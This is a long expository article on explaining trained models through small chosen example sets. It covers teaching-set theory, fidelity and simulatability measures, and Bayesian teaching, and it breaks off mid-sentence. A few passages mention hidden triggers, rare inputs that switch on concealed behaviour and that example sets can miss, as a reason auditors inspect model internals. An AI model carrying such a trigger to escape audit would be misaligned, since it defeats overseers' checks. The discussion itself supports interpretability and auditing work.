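# Explaining what a model has learned through a small set of chosen examples

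## Describing a model by what it does

Example-based explanation describes a trained machine learning model by showing a small number of inputs and the model's outputs for them. Someone who studies the examples should be able to predict the model's outputs for other inputs. The method is part of explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of trained models understandable to people, and it draws on two older bodies of work. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have studied how few labelled examples a teacher needs to convey a rule to a learner. Cognitive scientists have studied how people teach one another by example and what a learner infers from the teacher's choice of examples.

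A trained model needs explaining because nobody writes down the rule it follows. Training adjusts the model's weights, which can number in the billions in a large network, until its outputs fit the data. A person who reads those weights learns almost nothing about what the model will do. The *target model* is the trained model that someone wants to explain, and its *behaviour* is which outputs it gives for which inputs, regardless of how it computes them. An *example set* is a small set of inputs, paired with the target model's own outputs, that is used to explain the model. The *reader* is the person or program that sees the example set and infers from it how the target model behaves.

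### Behaviour and mechanism

A coding mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, shows how a model can be explained from its behaviour. Gemma was asked to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for such oddities and then edits the prompt to find their causes. When the parameters were renamed a and b, with the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These results led, without any examination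 of the model's internals, to the explanation that Gemma gives too much weight to the parameter names. Anyone can check this by editing the prompt.

*Mechanistic inspection* explains a model from its weights and its internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another. The model has to finish sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The experimenters run the model on one sentence but replace the activations of a few heads with those from its run on a different, donor sentence. If the output then follows the donor sentence, those heads carry the information about who receives the keys.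 The experimenters tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, and the smallest subset that passed their threshold had three heads.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) extends such work to a commercial system by tracing internal mechanisms in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the paper's finding that the model uses similar circuits, or groups of internal components, to process the same prompt in three languages.

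Someone who knows the Gemma result can make a decent guess about what happens with new parameter names without knowing where in the network the names cause problems. Knowing about the three heads in GPT-2 shows where a piece of information travels, but it may not be enough to predict how the model will continue an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

### Two examples or a hundred and one

Suppose a bank's model takes a credit score, a whole number from 0 to 100, and approves every score of 62 or above. The reader already knows that the model approves every score at or above a single cut-off and refuses the rest, but not what the cut-off is. There are 102 such rules, from a cut-off of 0 (approve everyone) to 101 (approve nobody). The example (61, refuse) eliminates every cut-off of 61 or less, and the example (62, approve) eliminates every cut-off of 63 or more. Only 62 remains, so the reader can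 work out all 101 of the model's decisions from two examples. Learning theorists call a set of examples a teaching set if only one candidate rule fits it.

The choice of examples matters a good deal. The pair (40, refuse) and (90, approve) is just as true of the model, but it leaves 50 possible cut-offs.

Now suppose that the reader assumes nothing about the rule. Any assignment of "approve" and "refuse" to the 101 scores is possible, which makes 2<sup>101</sup> candidate functions, about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Each new example halves the number of candidates. After 100 scores, two functions are left that differ only on the last score, so this reader needs all 101 examples. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) argues more generally that if every function is possible, a teacher has to show every input. A reader with an intermediate assumption, that the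 bank approves an unbroken band of scores that may have an upper limit, needs (100, approve) in addition to the original pair.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples a learner needs to locate a cut-off on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.001. A learner who receives random examples needs on the order of 1,000. A learner who chooses which inputs to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time and needs around 10. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs to give only two examples, one just on each side of it, and two would still be enough if the required precision were a million times finer.

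That result holds for any learner that considers only cut-offs and fits the examples without error. Zhu and colleagues also show how it can fail, using a learner that must find the slope of a line through the origin. If the true slope is 1, the single example (1, 1) is enough for ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line. Ridge regression, a variant that pulls its estimates towards zero, gives a slope of one half from the same example when the strength of the pull is 1. A teacher who knows about the pull can compensate by showing (1, 2), which is not on the line. An example set cannot include that point, because its outputs must be the target model's own, but it can include a better input. From (10, 10), the same ridge learner gets a slope of about 0.99.

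A set of examples explains a model only in combination with the reader's assumptions. These are the *candidate functions*, the rules the reader considers possible before seeing any example, and the *prior*, how plausible the reader finds each rule. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that every method of explanation contains a model of the learner, even if its designers don't state it, and that an inaccurate learner model produces unreliable and confusing explanations.

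Wrong assumptions can go unnoticed. If an accident of training made the bank's model also refuse a score of 77, the reader who assumes a cut-off would see the same pair, infer the same rule and be wrong about 77. People also bring assumptions of their own. In the experiments in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), participants who had no explanation expected an image classifier to label pictures as they would themselves.

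Programs can interpret examples using assumptions that no person shares. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018) describes a teacher network that conveys the concept "red" with a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. A person can understand these examples because colour is the only thing the two shapes have in common. But when the researchers trained the teacher and student networks jointly, the pair could settle on a code that was useful only to that student, in which two apparently random dots stood for a particular rectangle.

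### Other explanations that consist of examples

"Explanation by examples" has several meanings in the literature, one of which is a set of examples that explains a whole model. The bank can illustrate the differences.

An applicant with a score of 58 asks why the model refused her. An analyst could trace that one prediction to its sources by searching the training data for the past cases that most pushed the model towards refusal. The labels on those cases record what happened to earlier applicants, which may differ from what the model would now output for them, and the cases may not have scores near 62.

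The analyst could instead tell her that the model would have approved a score of 62. This counterfactual for one prediction may be the most useful answer for her purposes. As a set of examples, however, the pair (58, refuse) and (62, approve) leaves four possible cut-offs, 59 to 62, unless she also knows that 62 is the *lowest* score that would have changed the decision.

A summary of the data is different again. MMD-critic, which Yang and colleagues discuss, picks "prototypes" whose distribution matches that of a dataset as closely as possible, and "criticisms" that show where the match is poor. Run on the bank's raw list of applicants, it would return some typical scores and some unusual ones, and these would be the same if the cut-off were 40. In the version that Yang and colleagues describe, the method compares images using a neural network's internal features, so the network does affect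 which examples are chosen. The examples are still meant to represent the data, though, and a reader needs a further rule, such as "the model gives a new image the label of the nearest prototype", to predict anything from the prototypes.

### Fidelity and simulatability

*Fidelity* is how often the reader's predictions match the target model's outputs. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the usual formula for a classifier, which is the fraction of test inputs on which the two agree. That paper applies the formula to a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines fidelity broadly enough to cover predictions that someone derives from examples by a rule of thumb.

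Fidelity depends heavily on the test inputs. A reader who believes that the bank's cut-off is 60 is wrong only about scores of 60 and 61, so their fidelity is 98% across all 101 scores but 80% on the ten scores from 55 to 64. If the bank refuses 95 applicants in 100, a reader who has learned nothing and always answers "refuse" reaches 95%. For imbalanced cases like this, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, points to work that computes fidelity separately for each class.

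Fidelity measures agreement with the model, not with the truth. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), simple linear surrogates imitated neural networks closely but predicted the real quantity worse than the networks did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A reader who can perfectly predict the bank's model knows whom it refuses, but not whether those people would have repaid.

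*Simulatability* is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's output on new inputs. When the new inputs are edited versions of one the reader has already seen, the term is *counterfactual simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests this in two phases. The reader first sees an input, the model's answer and an edited input, and predicts the answer to the edited one. The reader then predicts again with the explanation added. At the bank, the reader might learn that the model refused a score of 58 and have to predict its answer for 65. The reader has to guess at first, but one who knows that the rule is a cut-off can answer correctly after seeing the example set. The explanation is scored only on how much the second prediction improves on the first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also uses a baseline in which the reader has no explanation.

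*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the baseline is necessary. The study used language models as readers and balanced the test so that the target model was wrong on half of the items. A reader who ignored the target model and always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, the readers scored above 0.7 from only a description of the task and the names of the classes, so they matched at least 40% of the target model's errors without any information about that model. Without this baseline, a score of 0.7 after an explanation would have looked like success.

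Neither measure tests whether the explanation describes the process inside the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the word faithfulness only for that kind of accuracy, although other authors use it as a synonym for fidelity.

### Whether behaviour is enough

The argument for working from behaviour often starts with an analogy to psychology. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that if research on a model's internals is a kind of neuroscience, there should also be a psychology, in which people work out how language models operate by watching what they do. He had modest questions in mind, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name that occurred 100 tokens earlier than one that occurred 50 tokens earlier (a token is a word or part of one). Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence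 via Bayesian Teaching*, argue from the user's side. They call data "the natural common language between a user and any model", because every machine learning model trains on data and experts in a subject know its data even if they know nothing about networks. They concede that examples alone do not cover everything philosophers and cognitive scientists mean by explanation. A commenter on *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher who was leaving mechanistic work, goes furthest, arguing that input–output behaviour is the only thing about a language model that fundamentally matters and that researchers who can generalise about it directly may as well skip the internals.

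However, similar behaviour can have different causes. The bank's model might compare each score with 62, or it might look up the answer in a table of 101 entries, and no set of examples drawn from those scores could show which it does. He and colleagues prove a stronger version of this for two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without. The two have identical input–output statistics at the moment when the output appears, so no number of trials that set the input and read that output can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the number of internal units that carried the answer was two in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The best-known example is less certain.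 *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on clock-style addition, where 8 + 6 makes 2, learn one of two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks from that work in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found nearly the same internal geometry in both kinds, and concluded that the algorithm is the same. How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which scores the bank refuses can ignore the mechanism, but an auditor who suspects a hidden trigger, a rare input feature that switches on behaviour not seen otherwise, has a reason to look inside.

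## How few examples can identify a function

Two examples were enough to identify the bank's cut-off, but a reader who assumed nothing about the rule needed all 101. Most rules worth explaining require a number somewhere in between, and for many of them learning theorists have proved what that number is.

The proofs mostly concern functions with two outputs, yes and no. Let X be a finite set of possible inputs and C the set of candidate functions, each of which labels every input in X. A *teaching set* for a function c in C is a set of inputs, with c's labels, that no other function in C fits. The *teaching dimension* of C is the size of the smallest teaching set for the function that is hardest to teach:

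TD(C) = max<sub>c ∈ C</sub> min<sub>T ∈ S(c)</sub> |T|

Here S(c) is the collection of all teaching sets for c, and |T| is the number of examples in T. Goldman and Kearns (1992) gave this definition in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. Shinohara and Miyano reached the same idea independently, as did Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992) in *On Exact Specification by Examples*, where they call the size of the smallest teaching set for a single function its specification number.

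Under the definition, the reader only has to settle on a candidate that fits every example. How the reader searches for it doesn't matter, because only one candidate fits them all.

### Ruling out every rival

A rival is any candidate other than the target model's own function. An example rules out a rival if the rival gives that input a different label. For each rival, a teaching set must contain at least one input that rules it out. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting-set problem. It can also be stated as the set-cover problem, where each input "covers" the rivals it rules out and the aim is to cover them all with as few inputs as possible. Goldman and Kearns prove the equivalence. Since one input per rival is enough, no function needs more examples than it has rivals.

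Finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The problem stays hard even if at most three candidate functions output "yes" on each input.

A simple approximation called the greedy method works fairly well, though. It picks the example that rules out the most rivals, then the one that rules out the most of the remaining rivals, and so on. For the bank's cut-off of 62, it first picks (61, refuse), which rules out 62 rivals, and then (62, approve), which rules out the other 39.

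The greedy method can also miss the smallest set. Suppose there are six rivals, A to F. One input rules out A, B, C and D, a second rules out A, C and E, a third rules out B, D and F, and every other input rules out at most one. The greedy method takes the first input and then needs two more, but the second and third inputs alone would have been enough. Chvátal proved that with m rivals, the greedy set is at most 1 + ln m times the size of the smallest set, or about 8 times for a thousand rivals and 15 times for a million.

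This guarantee assumes that someone can list the rivals. Goldman and Kearns note that a class of functions is usually described briefly, as in "all rules of this form", and they leave open how hard the problem is in that case. For a class like "all neural networks with this architecture", the list is far too long to write down, so the greedy method needs a substitute.

### Three cases with numbers

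Suppose a model outputs "yes" inside some rectangle on a 20 × 20 grid and "no" outside it. The reader knows this much but not which of the 44,100 possible rectangles it is. Say that it covers columns 5 to 12 and rows 3 to 9. Six examples identify it:

- "yes" at two opposite corners, (5, 3) and (12, 9);
- "no" at the cells just outside the first corner, (4, 3) and (5, 2);
- "no" at the cells just outside the second corner, (13, 9) and (12, 10).

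Any rectangle that contains both corners contains everything between them, so no smaller rectangle fits. A larger one would extend past at least one of the four sides and include one of the four "no" cells. Goldman and Kearns also show that five examples are not enough in general. With only one "yes", a rectangle of just that cell would fit, and each "no" can block an extension on only one side. In d dimensions, the number of examples needed is 2 + 2d, so a box defined by ten measurements needs 22, however fine the grid.

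The points must lie on a grid. Gao, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) note that if the coordinates can be any rational numbers, no finite number of examples can single out a rectangle. A slightly larger rectangle can always be drawn that still excludes every "no" point.

In the second case there are 100 items, and the model outputs "yes" for exactly one of them or for none, which gives 101 candidate functions. If the model accepts item 37, the single example (37, yes) rules out the other 100. If it accepts nothing, the reader needs all 100 examples, since each "no" rules out only the function that accepts that item. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, although the average number of examples needed across the 101 functions is just under 2.

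The teaching dimension is 100 only because the class includes the function that accepts nothing. If the reader knows that the model accepts at least one input, the teaching dimension falls to 1. Goldman and Kearns prove more generally that if a class of N functions has a teaching dimension of at least N − k, there is one function whose removal lowers it to k or less.

A reader who wrongly believes that the model accepts only item 7, when it accepts nothing, already has a fidelity of 99%. Teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for exact agreement, and here nearly all of the 100 examples serve only to rule out an error on one item. Whether that error matters depends on the item. It would matter if item 7 were a hidden trigger.

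The "one item or none" class also shows that a class can be easy to learn from random examples but hard to teach exactly. The usual measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For this class it is 1. A class can also be hard to learn from random examples but easy to teach. Suppose 1,024 functions each accept one input that all the others reject, and each function's labels on ten shared inputs give its number in binary. The VC dimension is 10, but one example, the input that only the target function accepts, is enough to identify it.

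The third case is the class of all Boolean functions of n yes/no features. The reader needs to see all 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs, because for any input left out, another function in the class differs from the target model only on that input. Ten features require 1,024 examples, and twenty require 1,048,576. Every function in this class is as hard to teach as "none" was among the 100 items.

### Logical rules and weighted scores

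A reader who expects a particular kind of rule may need far fewer examples. Goldman and Kearns work through an "and" rule on five features that gives "yes" when the second and fifth are present and the first is absent. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the first two examples are 01001 and 01111, both "yes". They differ only on the third and fourth features, so those two cannot matter. Three more examples each change one relevant feature of 01001, and all give "no": 11001, 00001 and 01000. The reader has then seen five of the 32 possible inputs. In general, an "and" rule with r relevant features out of n takes r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if every feature is relevant.

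Only a few kinds of rule can be identified with so few examples. A survey of fragments of logic by Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues (2026) sets out which ones, in a result that goes back to work by Dalmau in 1999. If the reader knows that the rule uses only "and", only "or" or only "exclusive or" (besides the constants true and false), n + 1 examples are enough. For any richer set of connectives, no polynomial in the number of features and the length of the formula bounds the number of examples needed.

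Even so, a single extra fact about the rule can greatly change how many examples are needed. Take 20 features arranged in ten pairs, and a model that outputs "yes" if both features of at least one pair are present. Suppose first that the reader knows the rule is an "or" of ten "and"s, with no feature counting against a "yes". Goldman and Kearns's method then uses three examples per pair, or 30 in total: one with only that pair present, and one with each of its features present alone.

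Now suppose the reader knows only that the rule combines features with "and" and "or", in any number. For each input that has exactly one feature from each pair, the model outputs "no", but some rival outputs "yes" and agrees with the model on every other input. So the reader has to see all 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 of these inputs. Adding the ten inputs with a single complete pair gives 1,034 examples. The only difference between the two readers is that the first knows the number ten. As Goldman and Kearns remark, a teacher can force the reader to add terms to a formula but cannot enforce an upper limit on their number.

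Weighted scores are closer to what machine learning models compute. A linear threshold function gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, one such function gives four features weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 4. Five examples identify it among all linear threshold functions of four features: "yes" for 1100, 1010 and 0111, and "no" for 0110 and 1001.

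The reader can work out the outputs for the remaining inputs from these. For example, 0110 and 1001 together contain each feature exactly once, and neither exceeds the threshold, so the four weights add up to at most twice the threshold. 1100 and 0011 also contain each feature exactly once, and 1100 exceeds the threshold, so 0011 must fall below it. Similar comparisons show that all four weights are positive, and the other outputs follow.

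Identifying a linear threshold function of n features takes at least n + 1 examples. In 1995, Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor showed that "nested" rules, whose formulas add features one at a time and use each only once, reach this minimum. For example, "the first feature, or else the second together with either the third or the fourth" needs five examples. The three researchers conjectured that no other threshold functions reach the minimum. Lozin, Razgon and colleagues disproved this in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) with a family of counterexamples, one for each n from 4 upwards. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) reports the same refutation.

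At the other extreme, some linear threshold functions, such as the one that always outputs "no", need all 2<sup>n</sup> examples. For any single input, another linear threshold function accepts that input and nothing else. Its weights are +1 for each feature the input has and −1 for each it lacks, and its threshold is just below that input's score. The reader therefore has to see every input rejected to rule out all of these functions. With 20 features, the number of examples needed ranges from 21 to 1,048,576, depending on the function. The range is narrower if every feature matters and none counts against acceptance, but the upper bound that Lozin and colleagues cite for such functions is still 352,716.

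Far fewer examples are enough when there are two features that take many values. *On the minimal teaching sets of two-dimensional threshold functions* (2013) studies functions that divide the points of a grid with a straight line. As the grid grows, the average size of the smallest teaching set approaches 3.5.

### Readers who know how the teacher chooses

So far, the reader could settle on any candidate that fits the examples. A reader with a fixed way of choosing between candidates can learn from fewer. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, a learning algorithm that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Two examples are enough to teach it any flat boundary in any number of dimensions, if they are placed so that the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle.

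*Preference-based teaching* generalises this. The reader ranks the candidates and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples, so the examples only have to rule out candidates that rank above the target model's function. With the 100 items, a reader who assumes "none" until shown otherwise needs no examples to identify "none" and one example to identify any single item.

*Recursive teaching* derives the ranking from the class itself. The teacher removes the functions with the smallest teaching sets, then repeats the process with the rest. For the 100 items, the single-item functions are removed first because each needs only one example. "None" is then the only function left, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples needed at any stage, which here is 1, compared with a teaching dimension of 100. Preference-based teaching never needs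 more examples than recursive teaching, since it also allows other rankings.

*Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (Bressan, Chepoi and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern for ways of dividing a network of nodes in two so that any path without shortcuts between two nodes on one side stays on that side. If the VC dimension of the class is d, at most 2d + 2 examples identify any division, provided the two divisions that put every node on the same side are ruled out. With recursive teaching, the bound holds without ruling them out. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for finding these teaching sets, so the general hardness result need not apply to a class with enough structure.

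Recursive teaching also restores some connection with learning from random examples, because the recursive teaching dimension grows at most quadratically with the VC dimension. When Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2018, it was an open question whether the growth is only linear.

Even with a ranking, if all Boolean functions are possible, the one ranked last still needs all 2<sup>n</sup> examples.

*Non-clashing teaching* can do better even there. The teacher assigns an example set to every candidate in advance. For any two candidates, their two sets taken together must contain at least one example that fits only one of them. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and all four functions are possible. One example is then enough for each:

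| Function | Example shown |
|---|---|
| "no" to both | (A, no) |
| "yes" to both | (A, yes) |
| "yes" to A only | (B, no) |
| "yes" to B only | (B, yes) |

A reader who sees (B, no) knows that the function outputs either "no" for both A and B or "yes" for A only. If it were "no" for both, the teacher would have shown (A, no), so it must be "yes" for A only. Pairing the inputs like this halves the number of examples needed to identify a function among all Boolean functions, from 1,024 to 512 for ten features.

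This may look like cheating, and theorists have had to decide what counts as cheating. Zhu and colleagues describe an obvious trick in which teacher and reader number all the functions and all the inputs, and the teacher conveys function 12 by showing input 12, whatever its label. One example is then always enough, but the labels play no part. Goldman and Mathias proposed ruling out this kind of collusion by requiring that a reader who infers a function from a set of examples still infer it after seeing more correct examples of the same function. The numbering trick fails this requirement because a second example introduces a second number.

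The non-clashing condition follows from this criterion. Suppose the example sets for two different functions, taken together, fit both functions. The combined set contains the first function's examples plus others that are also correct for it, so a reader who sees the combined set must infer the first function. By the same reasoning, the reader must infer the second, which is a contradiction. *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026) cites a proof that non-clashing teaching needs the fewest examples of any method that presents them all at once and meets the criterion.

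Their own results include constant bounds for some classes. One such class is built from a planar graph, a network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and each candidate function accepts one node and its direct neighbours. Five examples are enough however large the graph is, or seven if the teacher may show only "yes" examples. But finding the best assignment of example sets is NP-hard in general, and so is deciding whether one example per function is enough. It is still unknown whether non-clashing teaching can ever need more examples than the VC dimension.

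Much of this saving is probably unavailable when we explain a model to a person. The criterion excludes codes that break when someone adds an example, but it still allows conventions that nobody would guess. Without the table above, no one would take (B, no) to mean that the model accepts A. Preferences that the reader already has, such as assuming "none" until shown otherwise, are more useful, and methods such as Bayesian teaching try to exploit them.

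### Readers whose candidate functions are unknown

All of these results require the teacher to know which functions the reader considers. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where the teacher doesn't know this, and its results are discouraging for a teacher who has to choose all the examples in advance.

The proof uses inputs with several numerical features. With three features, the inputs are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and the same three with every sign reversed. The target model outputs "yes" if the numbers are positive and "no" if they are negative. The reader looks for a cut-off on only one feature, but the teacher doesn't know which one. If it is the first, the examples (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3) are enough, because they lie closest to zero on that feature. If the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3), every "yes" example has a first feature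 of at least 2, so the reader could put the cut-off at 1.5 and get (1, 2, 3) wrong. Each of the other two features needs a different pair for the same reason, so the teacher has to show all six inputs. With 50 features, the teacher would have to show all 100 inputs, although two would be enough if the teacher knew which feature the reader used.

The paper's abstract describes this as doing no better than random examples. When the set of possible inputs is infinite, the analysis replaces it with a random sample of order d/ε inputs, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the tolerated error rate. A teacher who has to label the whole sample is therefore giving the reader random examples. This is a worst case, built so that the important inputs differ completely from one reader to the next, so it doesn't show that carefully chosen examples are useless for readers who have more in common.

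A teacher who can test the reader along the way recovers most of the loss. In each round, the reader proposes a function that fits the examples so far, and the teacher checks it on every input in X. Each input has a weight, which starts at 1/|X|, and a random threshold. The teacher doubles the weights of the inputs the reader got wrong until those weights add up to at least 1. Any input whose weight passes its threshold becomes a new example, so the inputs the reader keeps getting wrong are the most likely to be chosen. The teacher doesn't need a list of the rival functions, because the reader proposes them one at a time.

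If the smallest teaching set for this reader has t examples and the reader considers |H| candidate functions, the expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t log<sub>2</sub>(2|X|)) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

where δ is the permitted chance that the procedure overruns its limit of about t log(2|X|) rounds. The teacher needs an upper bound on |H| but no other information about the candidates. For a reader who considers cut-offs on one unknown feature, with a million inputs and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 690 examples. The best possible set has two, and a teacher who cannot interact may need all million.

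The testing itself takes a lot of work because the procedure checks every input, usually many times. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that any teacher in this position has to either test or show every input, because the reader might be considering a rival function that differs only on an input the teacher skipped. They conclude that the method suits machines better than people.

If the reader can also report being unsure, the teacher needs only one pass through the inputs, in random order, giving a label only when the reader's remaining candidates disagree about it. The number of examples needed depends on how much the rivals' errors overlap, but for cut-offs on a line it again grows only with powers of the logarithms of |X| and |H|.

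### Neural networks

Some of these results apply directly to neural networks. A single artificial neuron with a yes/no output is a linear threshold function, and adding candidates to a class never makes a function easier to teach. So if the reader's candidates include all single neurons on n yes/no features, identifying a network that always outputs "no" takes all 2<sup>n</sup> examples.

Numerical outputs carry more information, and a finite set of examples with such outputs can be enough to identify a function. A ReLU network is built from units that output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the network has one numerical input, one numerical output and a single hidden layer of k units, its graph is a connected line of straight pieces with at most k kinks, one per unit. When the graph has all k kinks and the reader knows k, two examples on each straight piece determine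 the whole function. That makes 2k + 2 examples, or 22 for a network with ten units. Examples from neighbouring pieces don't all lie on one straight line, so any other network of this kind with k units that fits the examples must also have a kink between each pair of neighbouring pieces. Those are all the kinks it can have, so it must be straight everywhere else. The two examples on each piece therefore fix its line, and the kinks lie where neighbouring lines cross.

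These examples determine what the network computes but not its weights, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves every output unchanged. With several inputs, the kinks become flat creases, and a finite set of examples along enough straight lines through the input space is again sufficient if each unit has its own crease. In deeper networks, creases can bend where they meet those of earlier layers, so this argument no longer works.

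Knowing k is the most important condition. If the reader thinks the network might have three more units than it needs, no finite set of examples is enough, because three units can produce a narrow spike between two neighbouring examples and change nothing elsewhere. Networks used in practice generally have many more units than they need. A finite set also fails if the examples show only "yes" or "no" and the boundary can be anywhere on a continuous scale, for the same reason as with the rectangles.

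Dasgupta and colleagues remark that it is unclear how knowing a network's number of layers and units would help a teacher choose a teaching set. They did try their interactive procedure on one network, a convolutional network that classifies 60,000 pictures of clothing, to shrink its training data. The procedure stopped once a network trained on the smaller set came within 0.01 of the accuracy of one trained on all the data. Two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, so meeting this standard is far from enough to identify a function. With the same stopping rule, the procedure chose 19 of 4,000 examples for a support vector machine on artificial data with a curved boundary, and 4,445 of 60,000 for another that reads handwritten digits. The digit set is a useful reduction in training data but still far more than a person could study.

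## Methods that choose the examples for a particular reader

A teaching set has to rule out every rival candidate, even those the reader finds implausible. A teacher who knows which candidates the reader considers plausible, or which examples the reader can easily understand, may need only a smaller or simpler set.

### Choosing by the reader's belief

Bayesian teaching assumes a reader who holds a degree of belief in each candidate function and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. In the version that Yang and Shafto describe, the probability that the teacher shows the example set x to convey the target model Θ is

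P<sub>T</sub>(x | Θ) = P<sub>L</sub>(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ<sub>x′</sub> P<sub>L</sub>(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Here P<sub>L</sub>(Θ | x) is the reader's belief in the target model after seeing x. P(x) lets the teacher favour some sets, such as small ones, over others. The sum runs over every set the teacher could show and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If P(x) is the same for all sets, the teacher's chance of showing a set is proportional to the reader's belief in the target model after seeing it.

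In the bank example, the model approves every score of 62 or above. A reader considers only three rules, and the teacher can show that reader one of two examples.

| Candidate function | Prior | Belief after (55, refuse) | Belief after (95, approve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 62 and above (true) | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Approve 50 and above | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Approve 62 to 90 only | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 |

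The example (55, refuse) eliminates the cut-off of 50. The other two rules keep their odds of 4 to 1, so belief in the true rule rises to 0.8. The example (95, approve) eliminates the band and leaves odds of 4 to 5, so belief in the true rule is 0.44. With no preference between sets, the teacher shows (55, refuse) with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.44), or about 0.64, and (95, approve) with probability 0.36. The greedy method, which counts the rivals eliminated, would score them equally because each eliminates exactly one.

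The teacher could also show both examples, which brings belief in the true rule to 1. If P(x) gives a set of two half the weight of a set of one, the pair scores 0.5. That is higher than the score for (95, approve) alone, but not higher than the score for (55, refuse) alone.

The rule draws a set at random with these probabilities, so it would show the weaker example about a third of the time. Yang and Shafto point out that other machine-teaching methods choose the best set instead.

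Simon and Telle (2023), in *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, study a reader who names the single most probable function. The teacher needs the smallest set of examples that makes the target model's function the most probable. In the bank example, (55, refuse) is enough, but (95, approve) fails because the reader would still name the cut-off of 50.

Their reader also treats the examples as a random sample, which can lead it to choose the wrong rule. For example, the teacher might show only approved scores, while the reader believes that each was drawn at random from all the scores the model approves. The true rule approves 39 scores, the cut-off of 50 approves 51 and the band approves 29. After one approved score of 70, the reader multiplies the priors of these rules by 1/39, 1/51 and 1/29 respectively, which leaves the true rule slightly more probable than the others. Each further approved score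 between 62 and 90 makes the band more probable relative to the other two, because the band approves the fewest scores. At the fifth example, the reader switches to the band, although all five examples also fit the true rule.

This violates Goldman and Mathias's criterion that further correct examples must not overturn a correct inference. Simon and Telle argue that it isn't cheating as long as the reader's probabilities reflect facts about the world. They also prove that the number of examples needed is at most the VC dimension if the reader's probabilities suit the class as well as possible. However, someone explaining a model to a person cannot choose that person's prior.

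The search takes a lot of computation, because there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose ten examples from 1,000, and the formula requires the reader's belief after seeing each set. Yang and Shafto approximate the calculation by random sampling, and report that most of the early work used simple stimuli and concepts. In one test, researchers modelled an infant as a program that sorts speech sounds into clusters. They used Bayesian teaching to select the sounds that would best convey the vowel categories of adult speech. The selection was consistent with the way adults talk to infants, including the puzzling fact that some vowels become more alike or more variable. This suggests that the rule partly describes how people teach, but the test didn't involve explaining a trained model. A trial with images came closer to doing that. People who saw the selected examples reproduced a model's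 categories better than people who saw the examples the model rated most probable.

The rule needs two changes before it can explain an arbitrary model. Yang and Shafto take their examples from the training data, so the teacher has to replace the labels with the target model's outputs. For a deep network, Θ is the list of weights, and nobody holds beliefs about millions of weights, so the teacher also needs a separate account of which rules a person would consider.

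### Choosing short examples

Counting examples ignores how long they are, and one example can be enormous. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, count the bits needed to write the examples down instead. The *teaching size* of a function c is

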